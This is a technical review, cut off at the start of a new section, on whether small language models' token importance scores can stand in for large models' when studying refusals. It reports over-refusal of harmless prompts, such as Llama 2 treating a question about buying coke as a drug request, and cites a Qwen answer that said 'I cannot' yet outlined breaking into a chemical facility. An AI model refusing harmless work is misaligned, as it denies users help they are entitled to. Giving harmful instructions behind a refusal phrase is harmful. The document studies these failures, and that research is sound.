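# Do token importance scores from small language models predict what makes large models refuse?

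## How token importance and refusal are measured

Chat assistants built on large language models answer most requests and refuse some, and the wording of a request can affect whether the model refuses. Token importance scores, also called attribution scores, are the usual tool for studying this effect. Here, each score measures how much one piece of the input, typically a word, pushed the model towards refusing or complying.

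The direct way to find out which words made a large model refuse is to change the prompt and run the model again, once for every word, which takes a lot of compute. Other methods need the model's internal numbers, which the owners of closed models do not release. A small open model avoids both problems, since anyone can download it and running it takes little compute. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, estimate that one run takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly a ninth of the compute of one with 70 billion. A common shortcut is therefore to compute the scores on the small model (the surrogate) and treat them as an explanation of the large one (the target).

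In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied 25 chat models. For each model, they recorded which prompts in a sample of 30,000 it refused, trained a small text classifier to predict those refusals, and computed importance scores on the classifier instead of the chat model. They then put the three highest-scoring words of a prompt into new, harmless prompts meant to make the chat model refuse. Their list of trigger words depends on the classifier's scores being right, but their final refusal rates do not, because they measured those on the chat models themselves. Other researchers skip the training step and compute the scores on an ordinary small chat model, often a smaller model from the same family as the target.

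### From a refusal to a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, choosing one, and repeating. Developers further train chat models to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse harmful requests.

Some answers neither fully refuse nor fully comply. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which covers answers that decline and then help anyway. They were studying over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, one version of Meta's Llama 2 treated "Where can I buy a can of coke?" as a request for illegal drugs. The researchers wrote 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill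 a Python process" (killing a process means stopping a running program). They attributed the false refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. Such words, called trigger words here, make refusal more likely whatever the request means.

Scoring words requires a single number for how close the model is to refusing. Three such measures are common, and they have quite different requirements.

The refusal log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying:

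$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{P_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{1 - P_{\text{refuse}}(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. A value of 0 means refusal and compliance are equally likely, −3 means about a 5% chance of refusal, and +3 means about a 95% chance. The logarithm spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, which would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) estimate $P_{\text{refuse}}$ from one run of the model, without generating any text. Each model opens its refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" in Llama 3 and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" in Qwen. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that begin those phrases and count everything else as compliance. The measure is crude, since the only refusal token for Llama 3 is "I", and a compliant answer that opens with "I'd be glad to" would also count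 towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues call it a proxy and regard generating and judging the full answer as more accurate.

A closed model can sometimes supply log-odds too. Models turn raw token scores into probabilities by dividing by a total taken over the whole vocabulary, and outsiders cannot see that total. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of one token from that of another:

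$$\log P(t) - \log P(s) = \text{logit}_t - \text{logit}_s$$

Two log-probabilities are therefore enough. Chlenski and colleagues used this for question answering and other classification tasks, where $t$ and $s$ are answer labels such as True and False. For refusal, one would have to pick a token that typically opens a refusal and another that opens an answer. Many providers return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, so the refusal token may be missing when the model is very likely to comply. Some return none, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families.

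A second measure is the log-probability of one fixed refusal phrase. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used $\log p(\text{"I can't"})$ for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts in their set. They fitted a simple model to predict this log-probability, and on one set of harmful prompts the cut-off that best separated refused prompts from answered ones was about −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. The log-probability's absolute level therefore cannot be used as the chance of refusal. It may still rise and fall with the tendency to refuse, which is enough for comparing two versions of a prompt.

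The remaining option is to sample several answers from the model and count the refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) drew ten answers per prompt in most of its experiments and had another language model label each one as an explicit refusal or not. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on any model that answers questions, but the resulting refusal rate is noisy. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the standard error of a rate from ten answers is about 16 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 22 points, which can easily hide a word's effect on a single prompt. Converting the rate into log-odds does not help, since zero refusals in ten gives minus infinity. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which reduces the noise.

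Counting refusals also requires a reliable way to label them. Arditi and colleagues searched answers for any of twelve phrases such as "I apologize" and "I am unable to", and they show that this method can mislabel answers. One Qwen answer contained "I cannot" but went on to outline how to break into a chemical facility. Pu and colleagues combined a phrase search with a language-model judge and checked 500 answers by hand. The automatic labels had 94% precision (the share of labelled refusals that were real) and 91% recall (the share of real refusals that the labels caught). Even a perfect label would group together refusals made because a request is dangerous, because the model lacks the ability, or because the request is too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these kinds of refusal correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal activations.

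### Scoring the words

Leave-one-out ablation is the simplest scoring method. One deletes a word, runs the model again, and takes the difference:

$$s_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without word $i$. A positive score means that the word pushed towards refusal, a negative one that it pushed towards compliance. A prompt of $n$ words needs $n + 1$ runs, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. With refusal rates in place of log-odds and ten answers per version, a prompt of 200 words needs 2,010 answers. Liu and colleagues, who work on question answering, use the same formula with the log-probability of the model's whole response in place of $\ell$, and they delete sentences or paragraphs where others delete words. When they bring in a surrogate, it does not write its own answer. It only assigns a probability to the answer that the target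 gave.

Deleting one word at a time can give misleading scores when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a model refuses only if two words are both present. Removing either one ends the refusal, so each is scored as if it caused the whole refusal, and the two scores add up to twice the real effect. If either word alone is enough to cause a refusal, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

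Gradient methods need no deletions. Inside the model every token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the rate at which the output would change if those numbers moved slightly. One common version multiplies this rate by the embedding itself:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Another version, which Liu and colleagues use as a baseline, takes only the size of the gradient. One forward run and one backward run give the scores of all the tokens together, however long the prompt, but the calculation needs the model's weights.

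A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss the effect of a larger change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A function rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so the gradient method assigns $x$ no importance, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A similar problem arises when refusal is measured as a probability and the model is already almost certain to refuse, because a small change to any word barely changes that probability.

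Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral starting point, the baseline $e'$, to the actual input $e$:

$$s_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell\big(e' + \alpha\,(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the small example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, one approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

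The scores depend on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using all-zero embeddings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much the choice can matter with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each input gets a score of ½ from a baseline of (0, 0), but from (1, 0) the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct because they measure changes from different starting points. In their search for trigger words, Pu and colleagues also divided each token's score by its frequency in English, which lowers the ranking of common words like "the".

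LIME and Kernel SHAP return to deletions, but they remove many words at once. One draws random subsets of the prompt's words, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write both methods in a common form, which for refusal becomes

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big[\ell(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big]^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

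Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the words to keep, $x_z$ is the prompt with only those words, $\pi(z)$ is the weight of that subset in the fit, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated formulas. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$. (Some authors call the fitted formula a surrogate model as well. It is a different thing from a small language model that stands in for a large one.)

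LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice, with no penalty term, yields the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M - |z|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of words and $|z|$ the number kept. With seven words, a subset that keeps one word or six has a weight of 1/7, while a subset that keeps three has a weight of 1/70. The fit therefore leans on the subsets where a word is nearly alone or nearly everything is in place. A word's Shapley value is the average change that it causes when one adds the words in every possible order. In both of the two-word cases above, where leave-one-out gives too much credit or none, the Shapley value gives each word exactly half. An exact calculation takes $2^M$ runs, 128 for seven words and over a million for twenty, so longer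 prompts need sampling.

Attention weights are the cheapest source of scores. While a model produces a token, its attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) assign a weight to every earlier token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the naive score as an average of these weights:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{L H |Y|} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in Y} A^{(k,h)}_{j,i}$$

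with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, and $A_{j,i}$ the weight on input token $i$ during the production of output token $j$ of the answer $Y$. The model computes these weights anyway, so they cost almost nothing extra. However, the average treats all heads alike, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention scores were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. Their own method learns how far to trust each head, with real deletions as the training signal. Plain attention weights have another drawback for the study of refusal. They are never negative, so they cannot separate a word that makes a refusal more likely from one that makes it less likely. The same is true of gradient sizes.

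| Method | Access to the model | Runs for a prompt of *n* words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities, or text alone with repeated sampling | *n* + 1 |
| Gradient | Weights | One forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Log-probabilities, or text alone with repeated sampling | One per sampled subset; 2ⁿ for exact Shapley values |
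| Attention weights | Internal activations | None beyond the run that produced the answer |

For most closed models this leaves the deletion methods, which need more computation as the prompt gets longer. The various importance methods also do not reliably agree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. How accurately the scores reflect the model that produced them is a separate question from whether they carry over to another model.

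### Comparing a small model with a large one

An invented example shows what "carrying over" might mean. Suppose a small and a large model have the refusal log-odds below for the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" A word's importance is the log-odds with the word minus the log-odds without it. The example covers only the three content words.

| Version of the prompt | Small model: log-odds | Small model: score | Large model: log-odds | Large model: score |
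|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | −0.5 | | −3.0 | |
| Without "kill" | −2.5 | +2.0 | −3.4 | +0.4 |
| Without "Python" | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Without "process" | −0.4 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Both models score below zero on the full prompt, so they are more likely to comply than to refuse. By that measure they make the same decision, but the small model would still refuse about 38% of the time and the large one about 5%.

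The order of the words is also the same. From the strongest push towards refusal to the strongest push towards compliance, both models have "kill", then "process", then "Python". Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. It replaces each score by its position in the list and compares the positions:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of word $i$ and $n$ is the number of words, assuming no ties. Every $d_i$ is zero here, so $\rho = 1.0$, the highest possible value. With only three words, two random orderings match one time in six, so a single short prompt proves little.

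Pearson's $r$ uses the scores themselves. It is high when one model's scores are close to a straight-line function of the other's:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

with $a_i$ and $b_i$ the two models' scores for word $i$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ their averages. In the example $r$ is about 0.88. Its square, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line through the other set accounts for, here about 0.77. Some studies report $r$ and others $r^2$, which matters when one compares them, since a correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.49 after squaring. Squaring also hides the sign, so two models with exactly opposite scores would have an $r^2$ of 1.

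The word with the largest effect on refusal is "kill" in the small model and "Python" in the large one, even though the small model looks like an excellent stand-in by these measures. Someone who studied only the small model would therefore pick the wrong word for the large one. Deleting "kill" cuts the small model's chance of refusal from 38% to 8%, but the large model's only from 5% to 3%. The large model complies mostly because of the word "Python", and deleting it raises the chance of refusal from 5% to 38%.

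Neither correlation reflects the fact that the small model's scores are positive on average and the large model's are negative. Pearson's $r$ subtracts each model's average before comparing the scores, and Spearman's $\rho$ uses only their ranks.

Top-word agreement does catch this difference. It is the share of prompts on which the same word has the largest effect in both models, so it depends on how "largest" is defined. The two models disagree when effects are ranked by absolute size, which is the ranking needed to find what decided the outcome. A study of trigger words might reasonably count only pushes towards refusal, in which case "kill" comes first in both models and they agree.

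The statement that a small model explains a large one can mean at least three things: the two make the same decision, they rank the words in the same order, or the same word matters most in both. In the example, the first two are true, but the third is false when importance is measured by absolute size. Two models can also share their most influential word but rank all the others differently, or have identical scores but decide differently because one starts closer to refusal. Which claim matters depends on the use. A small model used as a filter to predict refusals only needs to make the same decision as the large one. Someone who can run only a limited number of tests on the large model can use a shared ranking to choose which words to try first. Telling a user which word caused the refusal requires the most influential word to be the same in both models.

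Chlenski and colleagues build a related distinction into their measurements. Prediction fidelity is the $r^2$ between the log-odds of two models over a set of prompts, and attribution fidelity is the $r^2$ between the changes in log-odds when one makes the same deletions in both:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

where $S$ is the surrogate, $T$ the target, and $\Delta\ell$ the leave-one-out scores of all the prompts in one long list. On their main question-answering benchmark that list has 27,516 entries from 3,270 prompts, which removes the small-sample problem of the three-word example. Prediction fidelity is stricter than agreement on decisions, since it also takes account of how confident each model is. Neither measure reports whether the most influential word is the same.

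Researchers disagree on whether a small model's token importance scores can stand in for a large model's. Liu and colleagues, using evidence from question answering, treat a small model from the target's own family as a reliable stand-in when estimating the target's leave-one-out scores. Chlenski and colleagues studied question answering and similar classification tasks and found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the input led to it. They advise measuring a surrogate's fit before relying on it. Zhang and colleagues studied refusal and found that each model has its own ranking of words but that the rankings partly overlap. This fits a middle position in which models share a core of trigger words and differ on the rest.

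## The case that small models are good stand-ins

Language models from different developers learn from overlapping text and often give similar answers. The case for using small models as stand-ins starts from this similarity. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the homogeneity of language models and cites several earlier studies of it, including one reporting that models hallucinate alike.

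Deletion-based importance scores depend only on a model's outputs for the full prompt and for versions with parts removed. If two models gave the same output for every version, their scores would be identical, even if the models worked differently inside. Models that respond alike to ordinary prompts ought to respond alike when a few words are missing, so a small model could locate the text that matters to a large one. The argument is strongest within a model family, whose members share an architecture, training data and a training objective and differ mainly in size. Its weakest step is the assumption that models that agree on full prompts will also agree on altered ones, since Chlenski and colleagues found that models often agree on the full prompt but respond differently to the deletions.

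The studies behind this view tested question answering, sentiment classification, summaries and code, and several scored sentences or longer passages instead of single words. None measured refusals, so they are evidence about refusals only by analogy.

### Scoring the large model's own answer

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel developed AttriBoT to get leave-one-out scores for models with about 70 billion parameters without running such a model once per sentence. Their main shortcut is to compute the scores on a small model, which assigns a probability to the large model's answer instead of writing its own. The small model therefore does not have to be able to answer the question, as long as it assigns the answer a lower probability when the supporting sentence is missing. One could apply the same method to refusals, even where the small model would have complied, by giving it the text of the large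 model's refusal and measuring how the probability of that text changes when words are deleted from the prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel expect their method to help detect malicious prompts, but they tested it only on question answering.

They compared the sentence scores of Llama 3.1 70B with those of three smaller Llama models on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with about 41 sentences of text, and answering it required facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. Pearson's $r$ was 0.94 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for the one with 1 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores therefore account for about 88% of the variation in the large model's scores, and those of the 1-billion-parameter model, which is one seventieth the size of the large model, account for about 77%.

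These correlations depend mostly on a few sentences. In question answering, a handful of sentences have a large effect on the answer and the rest have almost none. If two models give the same handful high scores, $r$ will be high even if they order all the other sentences differently.

HotpotQA also includes human annotations of the sentences a reader needs. When it ran 300 times faster than the exact calculation, AttriBoT was only about 10% worse at ranking these sentences near the top, a smaller loss than in matching the large model's own scores. This suggests that models agree because the important sentences contain the answer, so any model that reads competently has to use them. Reading competently doesn't settle which words matter for a refusal, because whether "kill" or "Python" weighs more in a request depends on a model's safety training, which may differ between two models that read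 equally well.

The match also depends on the choice of small model. When Liu, Kandpal and Raffel replaced the small Llama with Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B, which come from other developers, the results got somewhat worse. They also repeated the main experiments with Qwen 2.5 72B as the target and smaller Qwen models as surrogates, and found nearly the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as in the Llama family.

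Two further shortcuts account for the rest of the speedup. The first stores the intermediate results for the part of the prompt before the deleted sentence, so the model does not recompute them on every run. This made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast. The second deletes whole paragraphs first, then looks for important sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. This works because the effect of deleting a paragraph was very close to the sum of its sentences' scores ($r$ = 0.97). With all the shortcuts, computing the scores took about a thirtieth of the time of generating the answer. The scores were also closer to the large model's true leave-one-out scores than those of the older methods in the comparison.

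### Testing a stand-in before using it

AttriBoT gives no warning when a small model is a poor match for a particular task. Liu, Yu and colleagues, a different group, built a framework whose central feature is such a warning. They use LIME and Kernel SHAP, which need the model's output on 1,000 altered versions of a prompt for each explanation. Explaining GPT-4o's outputs on 50 prompts therefore takes 50,000 queries, which they price at over $100.

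They studied 12 models, from a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion, and measured how well an explanation of one model fits another. They fitted LIME's linear formula to the small model's outputs, used it to predict the large model's outputs on altered prompts, and counted how often the predictions were right. For comparison, they fitted a second formula to the large model itself, which they called the oracle explanation. The table gives their results, in per cent, for predicting GPT-4o.

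| Task | Formula from Qwen 2.5 7B | Formula from Qwen 2.5 14B | Formula from GPT-4o itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 89.6 | 86.4 | 91.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 80.8 | 82.2 | 88.0 |
| Short factual answers (Natural Questions) | 89.4 | 91.5 | 97.7 |
| Film reviews | 70.9 | 73.5 | 78.4 |
| Fake news | 78.3 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| Short factual answers (Web Questions) | 84.3 | 85.2 | 90.1 |

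The small models reach between 90% and 98% of GPT-4o's figure, which is the basis for the headline result of over 90% fidelity. That result is relative to GPT-4o, whose own formula is wrong more than a fifth of the time on film reviews. Accuracy can also overstate how good a proxy is, because a formula gets credit for predicting whatever answer the large model usually gives.

Not every small model is a good stand-in. The preprint of the same work, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, gives results for every pair of models on the sentiment task, which has two possible answers. The formula from the smallest Qwen model predicted the small model's own output 99% of the time but GPT-4o's only 26% of the time, far worse than a coin toss. The formula from Qwen 7B predicted GPT-4o's output 89% of the time. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the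 formula from Llama 3.1 70B, ten times the size of Qwen 7B, reached only 81%.

The framework therefore tests each candidate once per task before anyone relies on it:

1. Draw a prompt at random and keep it only if the two models give the same answer.
2. Compute an explanation from the small model and another from the large one. Measure how accurately each predicts the large model on altered versions of the prompt, and call the results $q_{\text{proxy}}$ and $q_{\text{oracle}}$.
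3. Take the difference $d = q_{\text{proxy}} - 0.9\,q_{\text{oracle}}$, which is positive if the small model's explanation is more than 90% as accurate as the large model's own.
4. After each new prompt, compute the average difference $\bar d$ so far and its 95% confidence interval, $\bar d \pm t \, s_d / \sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ the number of prompts, and $t$ a factor from the t-distribution.
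5. Accept the small model if the whole interval lies above zero and reject it if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise draw another prompt. If 50 prompts bring no decision, reject it.

Suppose that after ten prompts the average difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.06. The factor $t$ is then 2.26, and the interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.093. The whole interval is above zero, so the small model passes. If the standard deviation were 0.10, the interval would include zero and the test would continue.

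Checking the interval after every prompt makes it more likely to rise above zero by chance at some point, so the real error rate could exceed the nominal one. This had little effect in the experiments, where Liu, Yu and colleagues compared the decisions with the small models' actual fidelity and found that an average of 98.9% of the acceptances were correct. Wrong rejections were more common, and with LIME the test rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the small models that should have passed. These rejections matter little when several small models are available, and at least one candidate passed for every large model in the study.

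A pass means that the small model's explanations are good enough on average, but some may still be bad for individual prompts. The framework therefore also checks whether the two models give the same answer to each prompt. If they don't, it discards the small model's explanation and computes one on the large model, because an explanation of one answer can't explain a different one. This check misses cases where the models give the same answer for different reasons. In the earlier example of the Python process, both models would most likely comply, so the prompt would pass even though a different word matters most in each. Only the test for the whole task could reveal such mismatches, and only if they were common.

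The saving depends on how often the large model still has to run:

$$\text{cost reduction} = \frac{C_{\text{oracle}}}{C_{\text{proxy}} + C_{\text{fallback}} + C_{\text{screen}}}$$

The cost ratio divides the cost of explaining every prompt on the large model by the combined cost of the small model's explanations, the large model's explanations where the answers differ, and the test for the whole task. For GPT-4o, the total cost fell by 90.5% on average, counting small models as free when they run on the user's own hardware. The remaining cost is for GPT-4o itself, about 7% of the original total for the sentiment task and 18% for the exam questions. Savings are smaller when the large model is cheap. Explaining GPT-4o mini with a small model billed per query cut the cost by a factor of only about three on these two tasks.

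Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested the explanations in practice. Prompts for GPT-4o often include worked examples, and removing some of them saves money. The researchers scored each example with Kernel SHAP and removed the least important ones for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. With scores from a small Qwen model, they could remove 91.3% as many examples as with GPT-4o's own scores, averaged over eight tasks. Many of the examples were dispensable anyway, and random removal reached about 75% of the number removed with GPT-4o's scores. On average, the small model's scores closed roughly two thirds of the gap between random removal and GPT-4o's scores.

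Another experiment relied on the sign of the scores, which also matters for separating words that push towards refusal from words that push towards compliance. The researchers added misleading examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. Accuracy on the sentiment task rose to 94.0% with the small model's scores and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random removal. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, accuracy was 90.7% with the small model's scores, 91.5% with GPT-4o's and 79.6% after random removal.

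Liu, Yu and colleagues warn that small and large models may diverge on problems that demand very strong reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. Their framework would then use the large model more often and save less. They suggest training the small model further to imitate the large one, but leave this to future work. The warning applies most directly to refusals by large models that reason at length about a request before answering or refusing.

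### Letting the small model narrow the search

A small model can be useful even if its scores are only roughly right. It can pick out the parts of the text that probably matter, and the large model can then score those parts itself.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested whether a small model's shortlist includes the sentences that a large model scores unusually high. They identified these outliers in Llama 70B's scores by repeatedly removing the highest score if it was too many standard deviations above the average. On HotpotQA, the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the outliers, compared with about 24% for ten sentences picked at random from 41. The other 15% are missed when the shortlist is used, because the large model then scores only the sentences on it.

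*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a small and a large model in the same way to score single words in long documents. LIME has trouble with long documents because a 6,000-word contract has 6,000 scores to estimate, and 1,000 altered versions are far too few. In Focus-LIME, the small model first scores whole paragraphs and keeps the best ones, then scores the sentences within them and keeps the best of those. Finally, the large model scores the words in the remaining sentences, using altered prompts that keep or drop each of those words at random and leave the rest of the document untouched.

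The researchers tested this on yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as the large models. They deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how much the large model's output changed. For GPT-4o on contracts, the result was 0.481 when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model narrowed the text and 0.489 when GPT-4o did so itself. Narrowing the text with the cheap model therefore barely reduced quality.

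Explanations from the Qwen model alone scored zero, even with 10,000 altered versions of each document. Ordinary LIME on GPT-4o also scored zero, with 1,000 versions. The method fails on documents of this length whichever model it runs on, so these results are weak evidence against stand-ins, and we can't tell from them whether the two models' word scores agree.

For refusals, using a small model to shortlist words for testing on the large model makes the weakest assumption. The decisive words would only have to appear somewhere on the shortlist, even if the two models' scores differed. This would mainly save runs on long prompts, such as a request with a document attached. For a ten-word question, deleting each word in turn takes only 11 runs on the large model if it returns log-probabilities, so a shortlist would save little.

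### Selecting what the large model reads

Engineers use small models in a similar way to make large ones faster. Before a model produces its first word, it has to process the entire prompt, a stage called prefill. *Speculative Prefill* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) shortens this stage by using a small model to select which parts of the prompt the large model processes. If the large model still answers well, the small one must have kept most of what the large model needed.

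The small model reads the whole prompt and drafts a few tokens of an answer, eight in the fullest version. The method then looks at how much attention each drafted token pays to each token of the prompt:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{k,h} A^{(k,h)}_{j,i}$$

where $N$ is the number of drafted tokens and $A^{(k,h)}_{j,i}$ the attention from drafted token $j$ to prompt token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $k$. Plain attention scores average over all heads, but this formula takes the highest value, so one strongly focused head is enough to mark a token as important. The method smooths the scores across neighbouring tokens, cuts the prompt into chunks, and passes only the best chunks to the large model.

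Liu, Chen and Zhang used Llama 3.1 8B to select text for the 70B and 405B versions. On questions about long documents, the 405B model kept most of its accuracy with only 10% of the tokens, and it produced its first word up to 7.66 times sooner. They conclude that token importance usually carries over between models of different sizes in the same family.

The results were worse when the answer depended on the whole text. In one set of tests, the 70-billion-parameter model had to find the most frequent words in a prompt of 32,000 tokens. Its score fell from 96.9 to 70.0 when only a tenth of the tokens were kept, while its score for retrieving single facts did not fall. Results were also worse for short prompts without examples, because they contain little that can be dropped safely. Many prompts in studies of refusal are short and have no examples, including the one-sentence questions that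 Röttger and colleagues wrote for XSTest.

*Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (Upasani, Raju and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models from different families. Such models split text into different tokens, so one can't directly use a list of important tokens from the other. The researchers convert the chosen chunks back into text, mark the gaps between them, and split the result into the large model's tokens. They report that the large models mostly kept 90 to 100% of their performance on the full prompt.

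Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about very long documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.2% with the full prompt. With a quarter of the text, it scored 29.4% when a small Llama made the selection and 29.6% when a small Qwen did. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so even a bad selection could not lower the score much, and the similar results are weak evidence that the two families are interchangeable.

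DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, is a better test. It scored 58.3% with the full prompt and 54.1%, or 93% of that score, with the 6% of the text that Llama 3.1 8B selected. When a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters selected the text instead, the score dropped to 47.9%, or 82% of the full-prompt score. Upasani and colleagues point out that this Qwen model natively handles only 32,000 tokens at a time, while the documents averaged about 248,000. On a task of finding errors in large programs, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74.4% to 62.4% when Llama 8B selected 15% of the text.

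Upasani and colleagues conclude that the selection depends mainly on the task and the meaning of the text, and little on the particular model. Numbers, names and key instructions attract attention in all the models they tried. This supports the argument from homogeneity only indirectly, because they measured the accuracy of the final answers and did not compare the two models' rankings. If a document repeats the important facts, a large model can answer correctly from a selection that differs from the one it would have made.

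### Comparing the selection with an oracle

McDanel, Li and Khaitan (2026) make a more direct comparison in *CLAA*. They let the large model write its full answer to the complete prompt and record how much attention each part of the prompt receives as the model writes. They call the resulting ranking an answer-informed oracle. It is unavailable in normal use because it requires the answer in advance, but it shows how well a selection could do if it reflected what the large model attended to while answering.

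The CLAA paper tested Llama 3.1 8B on 16 tasks with long prompts. For speculative prefill, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters selected which prompt tokens to keep. CLAA, the paper's own method, ranks prompt tokens by the large model's attention from the end of the prompt, before it writes an answer. The table shows the average scores.

| Share of tokens kept | Small model's selection | CLAA | Oracle |
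|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.99 | 47.13 | 47.83 |
| 20% | 44.57 | 48.12 | 48.39 |
| 40% | 46.55 | 48.72 | 48.88 |

With the full prompt, the model scored 49.32. Dropping 90% of the tokens lowered the score by 1.5 points when the oracle chose which tokens to keep, and by 7.3 points when the small model chose. CLAA came within a point of the oracle without using the answer, so it is not very hard for the large model itself to predict which tokens the answer will need. McDanel and colleagues conclude that the small model predicts the large one's attention poorly.

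The comparison with CLAA favours the large model somewhat. CLAA discards text only about halfway through the model's layers, so the earlier layers still process everything, whereas speculative prefill removes text before the large model processes any of it. McDanel and colleagues also chose a very small model to represent settings with limited memory, and the 8-billion-parameter model that Liu, Chen and Zhang used might do better. Finally, the oracle ranks text by attention, not by the effect of deleting it.

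The small model's disadvantage varied widely between tasks. On TriviaQA, where the question names the person or thing to look for, the small model scored 89.3 with a tenth of the tokens and the oracle scored 91.4. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, the small model scored 32.9 and the oracle 43.9. McDanel and colleagues attribute this variation to how easy it is to tell from the question alone which passages will matter. In their view, importance depends on the answer the model goes on to give, so it is not fixed by the prompt.

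A small model may refuse a request that a large model would answer, or answer one that the large model would refuse. AttriBoT avoids this problem by giving the small model the large one's answer, and the framework of Liu, Yu and colleagues does so by discarding prompts on which the answers differ. Speculative prefill has no such safeguard. If the small model began to draft a refusal where the large one would have complied, it would rank the prompt's words by their importance to the refusal, which the large model would not give.

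## The case that models agree on answers but not on reasons

Two models can give the same answer to a prompt while relying on different parts of it, and comparing their answers does not reveal this. The case against using small models as stand-ins for large ones is that this happens often.

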